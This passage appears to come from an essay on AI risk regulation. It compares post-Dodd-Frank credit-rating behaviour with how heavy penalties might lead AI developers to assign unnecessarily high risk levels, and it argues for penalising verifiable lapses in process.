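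A large penalty can also lead developers to raise risk levels too often. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue credit rating agencies and gave the SEC more power to penalize them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no improvement in corporate bond ratings. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning low ratings for bonds that did not go on to default. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades had become less informative.

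The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, so S&P and Moody's had more reputation to protect. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the law made the agencies more protective of their reputations but not more accurate. The 2008 crisis had also damaged those reputations, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the law alone. The result is still what one would expect if an agency faces lawsuits for ratings that are too high and no comparable penalty for ratings that are too low.

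False warnings are less of a problem for AI than for bonds, since an unnecessary upgrade at least adds safeguards, but they still do harm. In the earlier example, the right time to upgrade was month 2 once users' losses from a pause were counted. An expected penalty of between about $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion would lead the developer to upgrade then. At $7.5 billion, it would upgrade immediately, when the chance that the model was over the threshold was only 5%. If every developer did this, 19 out of 20 such models would get the higher level without having the capability, and customers and officials would soon learn to ignore that level.

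No regulator could set a penalty that precisely, because nobody knows the real values of p, L or C. It would be safer to penalize conduct that an investigator can establish from dated records, such as skipping a required test, hiding a result or missing the deadline for a decision. A developer that ran the tests and published its doubts on time but turned out to be wrong should pay little or nothing. Otherwise its safest course would be to give every new model the highest level whose safeguards it could afford.
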